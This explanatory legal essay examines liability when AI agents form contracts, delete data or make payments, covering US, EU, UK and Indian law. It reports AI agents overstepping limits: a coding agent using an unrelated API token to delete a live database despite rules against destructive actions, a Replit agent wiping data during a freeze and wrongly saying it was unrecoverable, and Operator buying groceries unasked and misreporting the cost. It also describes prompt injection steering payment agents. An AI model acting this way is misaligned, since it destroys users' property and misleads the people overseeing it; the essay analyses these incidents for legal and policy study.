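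### Statutes that let software make contracts

Legislatures addressed the more basic question of whether software can form a contract long before language models existed. The main American law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. The section also covers contracts between a person and a program, such as an order placed on a website. Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces Ohio's version of the section.

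Under Arizona's version of Section 10 (Arizona Legislature, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*), a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the result if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the error promptly and must not have benefited from what they received. The typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no confirmation page.

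The section also applies when parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other misses an error by not following it, the first party can avoid the effect of the mistaken record.

India's Information Technology Act 2000 reaches a similar result. Section 11 attributes an electronic message to a person if it came from a system that the person, or someone acting on the person's behalf, programmed to operate automatically. This follows a 1996 UN model law on electronic commerce, which more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted in some form, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The wording fits a company with its own ordering system better than it fits a personal agent, which a provider programs for all its customers at once. An Indian court could still decide that the provider programmed the agent on each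 user's behalf, but that would be a strained reading.

The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, tried to close this gap with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that earlier UN laws assumed the contracting parties would program or operate their own systems, but people now use systems that are run by others and have little control over them. The new law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic software.

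Article 7 first applies any attribution procedure that the parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, meaning the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. UNCITRAL uses attribution only to identify the person behind an action and leaves the consequences, including liability, to other law. The drafters also considered a rule on whose state of mind counts, the issue that divided the judges in Singapore, but left it to the courts.

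Article 8 deals with unexpected actions. It is optional, because some of the drafters thought existing contract law was enough. Under it, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

- The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

This rule might have helped the two customers in *Quoine*. They could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and a reasonable trader would have known that. But the parties' agreement, including the rules of a platform they both joined, overrides article 8, and Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible.

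The rule would also treat honest customers of an airline's chatbot differently from dishonest ones. Someone in Moffatt's position, who had no reason to doubt the chatbot's offer of a late refund, could hold the airline to that offer if the chatbot had the power to make it, but a customer who coaxed the chatbot into selling a seat for one dollar could not enforce the sale.

### The $900 ticket, between traveller and airline

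In the flight errand, the traveller's agent and the airline's website are both automated, so two programs form the contract. Section 14 would recognise it in nearly every American state, and a country that enacted the UN model law would attribute it to the traveller. The traveller's $300 limit does not prevent either result. The table lists the ways the traveller might try to escape the contract.

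| Argument | What the traveller would have to show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral mistake, majority's test in *Quoine* | Whoever programmed the airline's site knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would pay $900, and meant to exploit it | Plenty of people knowingly pay $900 for a late booking |
| Unilateral mistake, dissent's test | Any reasonable seller would have recognised a gross error | An ordinary fare does not look like an error |
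| American rule on individuals' errors | The traveller made the error and had no chance to correct it | The agent made the error, and airline sites usually show the price before payment |
| Article 8 of the UN model law | The traveller could not have expected the purchase, and the airline knew or should have known this | The airline had never heard of the $300 limit |

The traveller might answer the third difficulty by arguing that the agent is only a tool, so its error counts as the traveller's own. That would fit how American law generally treats software. But the argument would not help much if the site displayed the price, because the agent had the chance to stop and, by the same logic, so did the traveller.

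The first condition in article 8 may become harder to meet over time. It depends on what the traveller could reasonably have expected, and as more people hear about agents that overspend, sellers can more easily argue that the traveller should have foreseen it.

The airline's knowledge matters more, and software design can change what the airline knows. If the agent sent the spending limit with the booking, in a form the airline's system could read, the airline could no longer claim ignorance, and the second condition in article 8 would be met. In the United States, if the airline had agreed to check such limits and failed to, the traveller could at least argue for cancellation under the rule on security procedures. Airlines have little reason to accept or check these limits voluntarily, since not knowing them currently protects the sale.

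Consumer law may give the traveller other rights against the airline, and the UN model law leaves those rights in place. The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for legislators, adopted rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting terms for deals between businesses, but the institute has not yet approved those terms.

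Unless the traveller has a consumer right to cancel, the airline will usually keep the $900. That seems fair to the airline, which sold a seat at its advertised price to a buyer who appeared to want it. Payment law separately determines whether the bank has to refund the payment. The traveller may also have a claim against the provider, whose agent ignored the limit. The UN model law does not affect such claims, but the provider's terms of use often will.

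## A coding agent deletes a company's database: what contracts and insurance leave with the user

A provider's terms of use can make a user's claim against the provider almost worthless. In April 2026, a software company lost its main database. The suppliers involved publish their standard contracts, so the case shows how such terms work.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It used Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Anthropic was the model developer, Anysphere (called Cursor below, after its product) was the provider, and PocketOS was both user and deployer.

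### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The deletion happened on 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

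To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live customer data, and the command erased the data and its backups in nine seconds.

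Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who came to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping its customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full access. In a Railway blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Users who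 deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions commanded by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to such commands. It also keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters.

Crane emphasized the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of their cause. The agent's instructions are better evidence. According to Crane, they included rules against destructive actions, but those rules, like the $300 limit in the flight errand, were only text for the model to follow.

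A similar deletion in July 2025 involved the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts its customers' databases. Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, was testing the agent when it wiped a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", promised a refund and started separating test databases from live ones, according to NDTV. Lemkin recovered the data by trying a rollback despite the agent's message that it was gone for good, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. Lemkin could take the whole problem to one company, whereas Crane had to deal with several suppliers, each of which could blame another or PocketOS.

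### What the contracts promised, disclaimed and capped

In September 2026, Cursor's *Terms of Service* made users responsible for any code that the agent ran without their review. The version in force in April did too, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Cursor has changed other clauses since then, so the cap on its liability may have been different in April.

Crane does not say which contract PocketOS had with Railway. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, last updated in January 2026, is for larger customers. Railway's ordinary *Terms of Service* also cap damages, according to the company's own summary. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that buy access to its models, presumably Cursor in this case.

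| Company | Promised | Disclaimed | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To defend its customer against intellectual property claims | Accuracy of outputs; indirect losses, including lost data | The customer's fees for 12 months |
| Cursor | Access to its coding tools, "as is" | All warranties; indirect losses; the risks of code that runs without review | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
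| Railway (enterprise) | Reasonable efforts to keep data secure and the service available 99.5% of the time | Loss or recovery of data; lost business | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence |

Several of these promises are weaker than they look. If Railway breaks its security promise and neither corrects the problem nor produces an acceptable plan, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. The agreement also makes customers responsible for their own backups.

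Cursor's clause on running unreviewed code makes the user "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature" and specifically mentions data loss. It applies only if the user has switched the feature on. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had done so, but the agent apparently ran the command without asking, which suggests it had.

Low liability caps are common among coding agents. Replit caps its liability at the greater of 12 months' fees and $100, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas. Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, sets its cap at six months' fees or $100, according to ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap*, so a customer would gain little by switching.

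### What PocketOS could have recovered

To see how the clauses combine, suppose the deletion cost PocketOS $50,000 in staff time and refunds, and PocketOS was paying Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500 a month. These figures are invented.

Under its September terms, Cursor would owe at most $1,200, which is six months' fees. To get that, PocketOS would have to show that the clause on unreviewed code did not apply and that its losses were direct. Staff time spent on repairs has a fair chance of counting as a direct loss, but refunds to customers are less likely to count.

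The enterprise agreement would cap Railway's liability at $6,000, but PocketOS probably couldn't recover even that, because Railway excludes liability for "loss, interruption, delay or recovery of any data". PocketOS might claim a credit for downtime instead. If an outage lasts more than 36 hours in a 30-day month, availability falls below 95% and the credit is a full month's fee, or $500. Railway could answer that its service was working and had carried out the command exactly.

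PocketOS could claim nothing from Anthropic in contract. The most it could realistically recover in total is therefore $1,700, or 3.4% of the loss. If Railway had not restored the data, the loss could have been many times larger, but the ordinary caps would have stayed the same.

Railway's enterprise agreement does not cap liability for gross negligence, so proving it would change the result. California law governs the agreement, and courts there define gross negligence as a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from what a careful company would do. PocketOS could argue that Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion but allowed no time to undo one made by software, even while it was encouraging customers to connect AI agents. That is a reasonable argument for ordinary negligence, but probably not for gross negligence, because Railway offered narrower tokens and kept the off-site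 backups that saved the data.

Bringing a claim has also become harder. In August 2026 Cursor began requiring disputes to go to court in two Texas counties instead of to arbitration (ConductAtlas, 2026), and few companies would hire a Texas lawyer to pursue $1,200. The new clause applies to disputes about earlier events as well, and Cursor treats continued use as acceptance.

### Why the rental firms cannot use these contracts

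The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so they could not have enforced even a generous promise in Cursor's, Railway's or Anthropic's terms. Under the rule of privity, outsiders cannot enforce a contract. A rental firm would have to claim from PocketOS, whose own terms might also cap its liability. The people collecting cars had contracts only with the rental firms.

Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets them enforce a term if the contract says so or the term is meant to benefit them. American courts have a similar rule for intended beneficiaries. Technology companies mostly use these rules to protect their suppliers. For example, one Anthropic document quoted by ConductAtlas makes the company's providers "intended third party beneficiaries" of its disclaimers.

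Privity also means that a cap does not normally bind outsiders. A rental firm could sue Cursor or Railway in negligence for its full loss. PocketOS could try the same against Anthropic, because the cap in Cursor's standard terms protects Cursor, its affiliates and their people but does not mention model suppliers. But American and English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship. Lost bookings are a financial loss, and a court might not treat deleted data as damaged property.

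Even if a rental firm sued Railway, PocketOS could end up paying. Under the enterprise agreement, if a customer's negligence, such as leaving a powerful token in a file, leads to an outsider's claim against Railway, the customer must cover Railway's losses. The cap does not apply to this obligation, so PocketOS could owe Railway far more than Railway could owe PocketOS.

### What limits disclaimers between businesses

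Courts enforce most disclaimers between businesses because they assume that businesses can look after themselves. Consumers have more protection, and regulators have pushed some companies to change their consumer terms.

California's Civil Code does not let a company escape liability for its own fraud or wilful harm. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state Supreme Court held that the rule also bars caps on damages for wilful harm, though businesses may still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract. The decision would not help PocketOS much, because nobody at Cursor or Railway meant to delete its data.

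Cursor's move to Texas law could help small customers. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act protects businesses with assets below $25 million as well as individuals, and its protections are hard to waive. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy live systems. If that description was misleading and PocketOS relied on it, PocketOS might have a claim under the statute despite the cap, though Cursor would reply that "can" is not a guarantee.

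English law restricts disclaimers more. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability in standard terms may have to show that the limit is reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power and, for a cap, whether the business could have insured itself. A cap with a $100 minimum would be hard to defend if the customer could not negotiate the contract, although a British customer would first have to overcome the clause choosing Texas law. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and generally do not let a company exclude liability for gross negligence.

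### What insurance might pay

PocketOS could recover so little from its suppliers that it would have to rely on its own insurance. Cyber insurance is the most relevant type and usually pays to restore data and replaces some lost income. Many policies were written with hackers in mind and require unauthorised access or a security failure. PocketOS had chosen the tool itself, and the tool used a valid token, so the insurer could argue that nobody broke in. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, and PocketOS would have a much better claim under one of those.

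General liability insurance would probably not cover the deleted database, because the standard American policy form covers damage to tangible property and does not count electronic data as tangible. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in this type of policy. These exclusions matter more for injury and defamation claims than for lost data, which the form already leaves out.

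Exclusions in professional liability insurance would do more harm to a company like PocketOS, because it would need this cover if rental firms sued it over lost bookings. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims that arise from any use of AI, by anyone. Read literally, the exclusion would remove cover even if a supplier had used the agent without PocketOS's knowledge.

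Other insurers have begun to cover AI losses. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched cover in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Such cover suits errors whose frequency an insurer can measure in advance, like a chatbot's wrong answers. The deletion of a database is harder to price because it is rare and very expensive, and because a fault in one popular model could hit thousands of insured companies at once. A policy that pays only when performance drops below a tested level may not cover a single disastrous command.

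### Whether the user should bear the loss

*« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that many people online sided against Crane. The case against PocketOS is fairly strong. PocketOS left a token where the agent could find it, and its own most recent usable backup was three months old. It also knew what the database was worth, which Cursor did not. A company cannot insure every customer's business for a modest monthly fee, and unlimited liability would make the tool much more expensive for careful customers too.

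Crane answers that PocketOS had bought the most capable model available and given it explicit safety rules, as suppliers recommend. The company could not inspect the model or test it on thousands of databases. Cursor and Anthropic are much better placed to learn how often agents ignore such rules, because they can study failures across many customers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Users who read such reports learn that the risk exists, but not how likely it is to affect them.

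A common principle in liability law places a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That was PocketOS for the missing backup and Railway for the instant deletion. Within days, Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions, which protects even customers who are careless with their tokens. No court ordered that change, and public criticism probably did more to bring it about than a claim capped at a year's fees could have. But a company with a smaller audience than Crane's could not count on the same response.

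## An agent buys what its user did not want: who bears the payment

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Fowler gave it an address and logged it in to several grocery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. According to the column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart. Fowler had walked away from the computer and learned a few minutes later, from a credit card app's alert, that Operator had bought the eggs.

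The egg order cost $31.43: $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, $3 for priority, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. OpenAI's Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which should have made it ask before buying anything. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements. According to AARP, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's later agent mode to refuse bank transfers.

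Fowler had not authorised any purchase, whereas the user in the flight errand had authorised one of up to $300 and the agent bought a $900 ticket. Contract law will usually hold the user to the sale itself, and the provider's terms may leave little to claim from the provider. The user can still turn to the bank or card company, which usually has to refund an unauthorised payment, but legislators wrote the definition of "unauthorised" with thieves in mind.

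### Debit cards and bank transfers in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, together with Regulation E, which implements it, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. How much the consumer can lose depends on how fast they report the problem:

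- If they tell the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen a card or password, they lose at most $50.
- If they take longer, they lose at most $500.
- If they leave an unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for more than 60 days, there is no cap on later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Carelessness does not raise the caps on the customer's liability, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

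But the caps do not apply if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made the transfer. That person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The regulation's official commentary applies this rule even to someone who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, such as a relative who borrows a card for groceries and buys a television. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to AI agents. On that reading, the bank owes nothing if the user paid for the $900 ticket with a debit card.

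A cardholder can therefore owe $50 when a pickpocket buys a $900 ticket, but the full $900 when the buyer is an agent that the cardholder chose and instructed. The two cases differ because a bank cannot know what a customer privately told a relative, and the customer can decide whom to trust. This reasoning works less well for software, because a user has known a relative for years but has usually had no chance to test an agent.

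Arguing that an AI agent is not a "person" in law would not help the user much. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the transfer, and if the provider made the transfer, the user had given the provider the card.

A better argument is that the user never handed over a card or bank password. Fowler logged Operator in to a shop that already had the card number. If the card had been a debit card, Fowler could have argued that he gave Operator access to a grocery account, not a bank account. The bank would reply that anyone logged in to the grocery account could spend money, and that Fowler got the eggs. The regulation does not clearly settle the point.

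The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, reads the law much as Goodwin does. Its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes and that these "could be costly".

Businesses have less protection still. State law based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs their payment orders. As Goodwin explains, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it and accepts a payment in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The $50 cap does not apply when a small company's agent overpays a supplier.

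### Credit cards and chargebacks

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, use of a credit card is unauthorised if the person using it has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50. Under the official commentary, the cardholder generally owes nothing for unauthorised online orders placed with the card number alone.

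In the flight errand, the agent had actual authority to spend up to $300. Implied authority might also cover a small booking fee that comes with any ticket. Apparent (or ostensible) authority probably covers the rest, because the airline knew nothing of the limit and could reasonably believe that the user had approved $900.

An Alabama appeals court reached a similar result about a human borrower in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Robert Martin lent a business associate his credit card and said to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 cap did not protect Martin, because he had handed over the card voluntarily. Courts decide questions of authority under state law, so a court in another state could rule differently, but Martin's private limit is very similar in kind to the $300 limit.

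Whether or not the agent had authority, a credit cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, normally within 60 days of the statement. Fowler would have had a better claim if he had refused the eggs at the door. The traveller's claim is weak because the airline is ready to provide the flight that the agent booked.

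Most card disputes go through a chargeback, a procedure under the rules of networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank sends the claim through the network to the merchant's bank, which takes the money back from the merchant. The merchant can contest this with evidence, such as a record that the buyer saw the price and ticked the "no refunds" box. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

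The networks also promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, which is more generous than federal law. Wells Fargo advertises this "Zero Liability" protection on its debit and credit cards if customers report the transactions promptly. But the promise covers only unauthorised transactions, so the traveller again has to show that the agent lacked authority.

When a chargeback succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin expects that some users who dislike what an agent bought will claim that the delivery failed. A merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its ability to take cards. Large merchants can demand in their contracts that the agent's provider cover such losses, but a small shop rarely has the bargaining power to do so.

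Agents could also move payments away from cards. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that technology companies are building cheaper payment systems, some based on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. Merchants pay for card protections through fees, so an agent looking for the lowest price might choose a system that has neither the fees nor the protections. A user who saves $10 on the ticket this way would have no chargeback if they later needed one. The risk is real, although banks have an interest in pointing it out because they earn the card fees.

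### Europe: consent and the two-factor check

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The UK copied this rule into its Payment Services Regulations 2017. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a card or password was lost or stolen, the customer may have to bear the first €50, or £35 in the UK. Customers who acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their credentials may have to bear the whole loss.

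European law has no general exception for credentials that the customer handed over. The user can therefore argue that they consented to a fare of up to €300, not €900. The bank can answer that it received the payment in the agreed form and knew of no other limit. The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

Strong customer authentication may prevent this argument. The rule requires two independent elements from three categories: something the payer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the recipient and create a code that works only for that amount and recipient, so the code fails if the price then rises from €300 to €900.

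All of this assumes a human payer. An agent can type a password, but it has no fingerprint, and a code sent to a phone proves little about the user if the agent can read the phone's messages. There are roughly three ways the €900 purchase could go:

1. The bank's app shows the user the airline's name and €900, and the user approves. The payment is authorised, even if the user did not look closely at the number.
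2. The user has given the agent a password and access to the phone, so the agent completes both steps. The user can say that they never consented to €900, but the bank will say that sharing the credentials was grossly negligent.
3. The bank skips the check. The rules allow this for many online payments up to €30, and for payments up to €500 if the bank considers them low-risk and keeps its fraud rate very low. A €900 ticket is above both limits. Fowler's eggs, at the same number of euros, would just miss the first exemption but could fall under the second.

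The check would prevent many expensive mistakes, but it also prevents an agent from buying an expensive ticket while the user sleeps. One possible way around this is a merchant-initiated payment, which companies use for subscriptions. The customer authenticates once, when setting up the arrangement, and the merchant collects later payments without another check.

EU and UK law lets a customer claim a refund of such a payment within eight weeks if they did not agree to an exact amount and the merchant took more than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who authorised "a flight for under €300" has a good claim if their agent buys one for €900. But the arrangement is between a customer and a particular merchant, and the user of a flight-booking agent does not know in advance which airline the agent will choose.

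The EU's institutions reached a political agreement in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will replace most of the directive's conduct rules after a transition period. The regulation concentrates on fraud. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as the bank, and will bear losses if they lacked proper fraud controls. They will also have to offer spending limits, which would stop a €900 payment if the user had set a €300 limit. The Commission's original proposal replaced "consent" with "permission", but it did not address whether an agent that exceeds its instructions has the payer's permission.

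In the UK, the Treasury's National Payments Vision of November 2024 set out a plan to take strong customer authentication out of legislation so that the FCA could write more flexible rules. Those rules could let a bank accept one careful approval of a budget instead of an approval for each purchase. That would make agents more useful, but the user would no longer see the $900 price before the agent bought the ticket. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also protects buyers with British credit cards, by making the card company share the seller's liability on purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. It applies when the seller misled the buyer or broke the contract, so it would not help with a ticket that the airline sold honestly.

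### India: limits inside the payment system

The Reserve Bank of India requires two authentication factors for most domestic digital payments. Under directions that took effect in April 2026, at least one factor in an online payment must be unique to the transaction, such as a one-time code. A bank that does not follow these requirements must compensate the customer in full for any resulting loss.

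In India, customers can approve recurring card payments in advance, and most later payments of up to ₹15,000 (less than $200) need no further check. A single airline ticket is not a recurring payment, and the $900 fare, roughly ₹80,000, would exceed the limit anyway. The user would have to enter a code or let the agent read it from a text message and enter it. Letting the agent enter the code defeats the code's purpose, as it does in Europe.

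India has also tried limiting in advance what an agent can spend. In October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the instant-payment system UPI, began a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay that let people shop through ChatGPT. It used a UPI feature that reserves money for a merchant. The customer approves the reservation with a PIN, and the merchant can then take several payments up to that amount without asking again. If the customer reserves the equivalent of $300 for an airline, a $900 payment from the reserve fails, whatever the agent does. But the customer has to pick the merchant first, so the feature suits weekly groceries better than a search across ten airlines.

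India is stricter with people who share their credentials. Under the RBI's 2017 circular on unauthorised payments, customers who caused a loss through negligence, such as sharing payment credentials, bore all of it until they told the bank.

### When a criminal is involved

The flight errand could also involve fraud. The agent might land on a fake airline website and pay $900 for a ticket that does not exist, or it might follow instructions hidden in a web page and send money to a stranger.

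With an American debit card, the result may depend on who made the transfer. If the agent sent the $900 itself, the bank can argue that the payment was authorised, and so need not be refunded, because the user gave the agent the card. Wells Fargo had already changed its terms to say that transfers a customer makes are not unauthorised, even if someone tricked the customer into making them. But if the criminal behind the fake site keeps the card number and takes another $2,000 the next day, the official commentary to Regulation E treats that transfer as unauthorised because the card details were obtained by fraud. The caps on the user's liability would then apply, and the bank would have to refund most of the $2,000.

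The user could argue that the criminal also made the first payment, because the criminal's hidden text controlled the agent. This argument seems good if the text took over the agent completely, but weaker if the agent relied on a convincing advertisement, as a person might.

A credit card gives better protection here. Because the ticket never arrives, the user can dispute the charge for non-delivery without discussing the agent's authority.

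In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally has to carry out a customer's own instruction, even when a fraudster has deceived the customer. Since October 2024, however, a compulsory scheme has required banks to refund most victims up to £85,000, minus a deduction of up to £100. The scheme covers domestic bank transfers but not card payments. It is designed for cases in which a fraudster deceives a consumer, and it is unclear whether it protects a consumer whose agent alone was deceived.

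The new EU regulation may be clearer on this point. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2025 agreement, a payment that a fraudster starts or alters will count as unauthorised, and the bank will be liable for the full amount. If hidden text changes the recipient of an agent's payment, a court could well find that a fraudster altered the payment.

The third possibility is that an outsider breaks into the provider's systems, steals the user's bank password and buys a ticket. The user gave the password to the provider, not to the thief, so the exception in Regulation E should not apply. In Europe and India, the bank would probably argue that storing a password with an agent was careless. The table estimates how much of a fare of 900 in local currency the user would bear.

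| What went wrong | US debit card | US credit card | EU and UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its limit | All | Probably all, unless the airline knew the limit | All if the user approved the amount; otherwise disputed | All if the user authenticated the payment |
| A fraudster deceives the agent into paying | Disputed, probably all | Little or nothing if no ticket arrives | Disputed; the UK may refund a bank transfer | Disputed |
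| An outsider steals the credentials | $50 if reported within two business days | $50 at most, usually nothing | €50 or £35 at most, but all after gross negligence | Nothing after a prompt report, but all before it if the user was negligent |

### What a signed mandate can prove

Many of these disputes depend on what the user allowed. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference. A mandate is a verifiable record of what the shopper authorised. The best-known design for mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express.

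The protocol relies on digital signatures. The user's phone holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from a particular text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one digit of the text makes the check fail. In the original version, an agent could book a flight in the user's absence as follows:

1. The user asks for a flight to Chicago next Friday for under $300.
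2. The agent turns this into an "intent mandate" that sets out what to buy and on what conditions. The format has room for a plain-language description, the permitted merchants, an expiry time and whether the purchase must be refundable.
3. The user checks the text and signs it on the phone, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The agent finds a flight, and the airline's system returns a signed "cart" with the exact flight and price.
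5. If the cart fits the intent mandate, the agent can go ahead, although the airline may insist that the user come back and confirm.
6. A "payment mandate" tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

If the user is present, they see the final cart and sign it directly, which is close to an ordinary checkout.

In the flight errand, a $900 cart would exceed a $300 mandate. The airline, the network or the bank could compare the two amounts with ordinary code and refuse the payment, but the signature does not enforce the limit unless somebody runs that check. If nobody does and the payment goes through, the signed mandate gives the user firm proof of the limit, so the user does not have to rely on a chat history that the provider controls.

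That proof would matter most for a credit card. An airline that received the mandate could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to spend $900, so the argument from apparent authority would fail. The benefit is less certain for a debit card, because Regulation E holds users responsible when they hand over their credentials, whatever the airline believed. A user could argue that a mandate sent to the bank gave the bank notice that payments above $300 were not authorised. A court might not agree, because the regulation describes notice that a person may no longer make transfers and does not mention notice of a spending limit.

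A mandate, like a tap on an approval button, cannot show that the user understood the text, and it does not cover conditions that nobody wrote down. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket would be nearly useless, but the signed record would show full compliance.

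A vague mandate is worse for the user than none. If the user signs "book me a flight to Chicago next Friday" without setting a price limit, the bank has strong evidence that the user authorised a $900 ticket. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the user signed, only that someone used the key on the phone, which a thief who has unlocked the phone can do too.

Card networks have begun to require similar records. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records. A company that follows these rules will probably avoid the network's fines, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

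### Banks rewrite their terms

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that by October 2026 American banks had detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts. Late that month, JPMorgan Chase blocked outside AI tools that log in with customers' credentials, and PNC restricted payments by agents it had not approved. Citibank changed its terms to treat an agent's transactions as approved by the customer, while Bank of America warned customers not to share their logins. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) summarises these changes, based on reporting by Wired.

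Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. According to the bank's notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is worded more strongly. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes a clause under which an agent's transactions count as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank does not review what agents do, even when they act on manipulated inputs. Customers who withdraw an agent's access must tell the bank and keep evidence that they did so.

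Wells Fargo's November terms change little when an agent merely overspends. Regulation E already leaves that loss with a consumer who shared a password. The May version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated transactions by a human delegate as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and the November terms mostly extend this to software.

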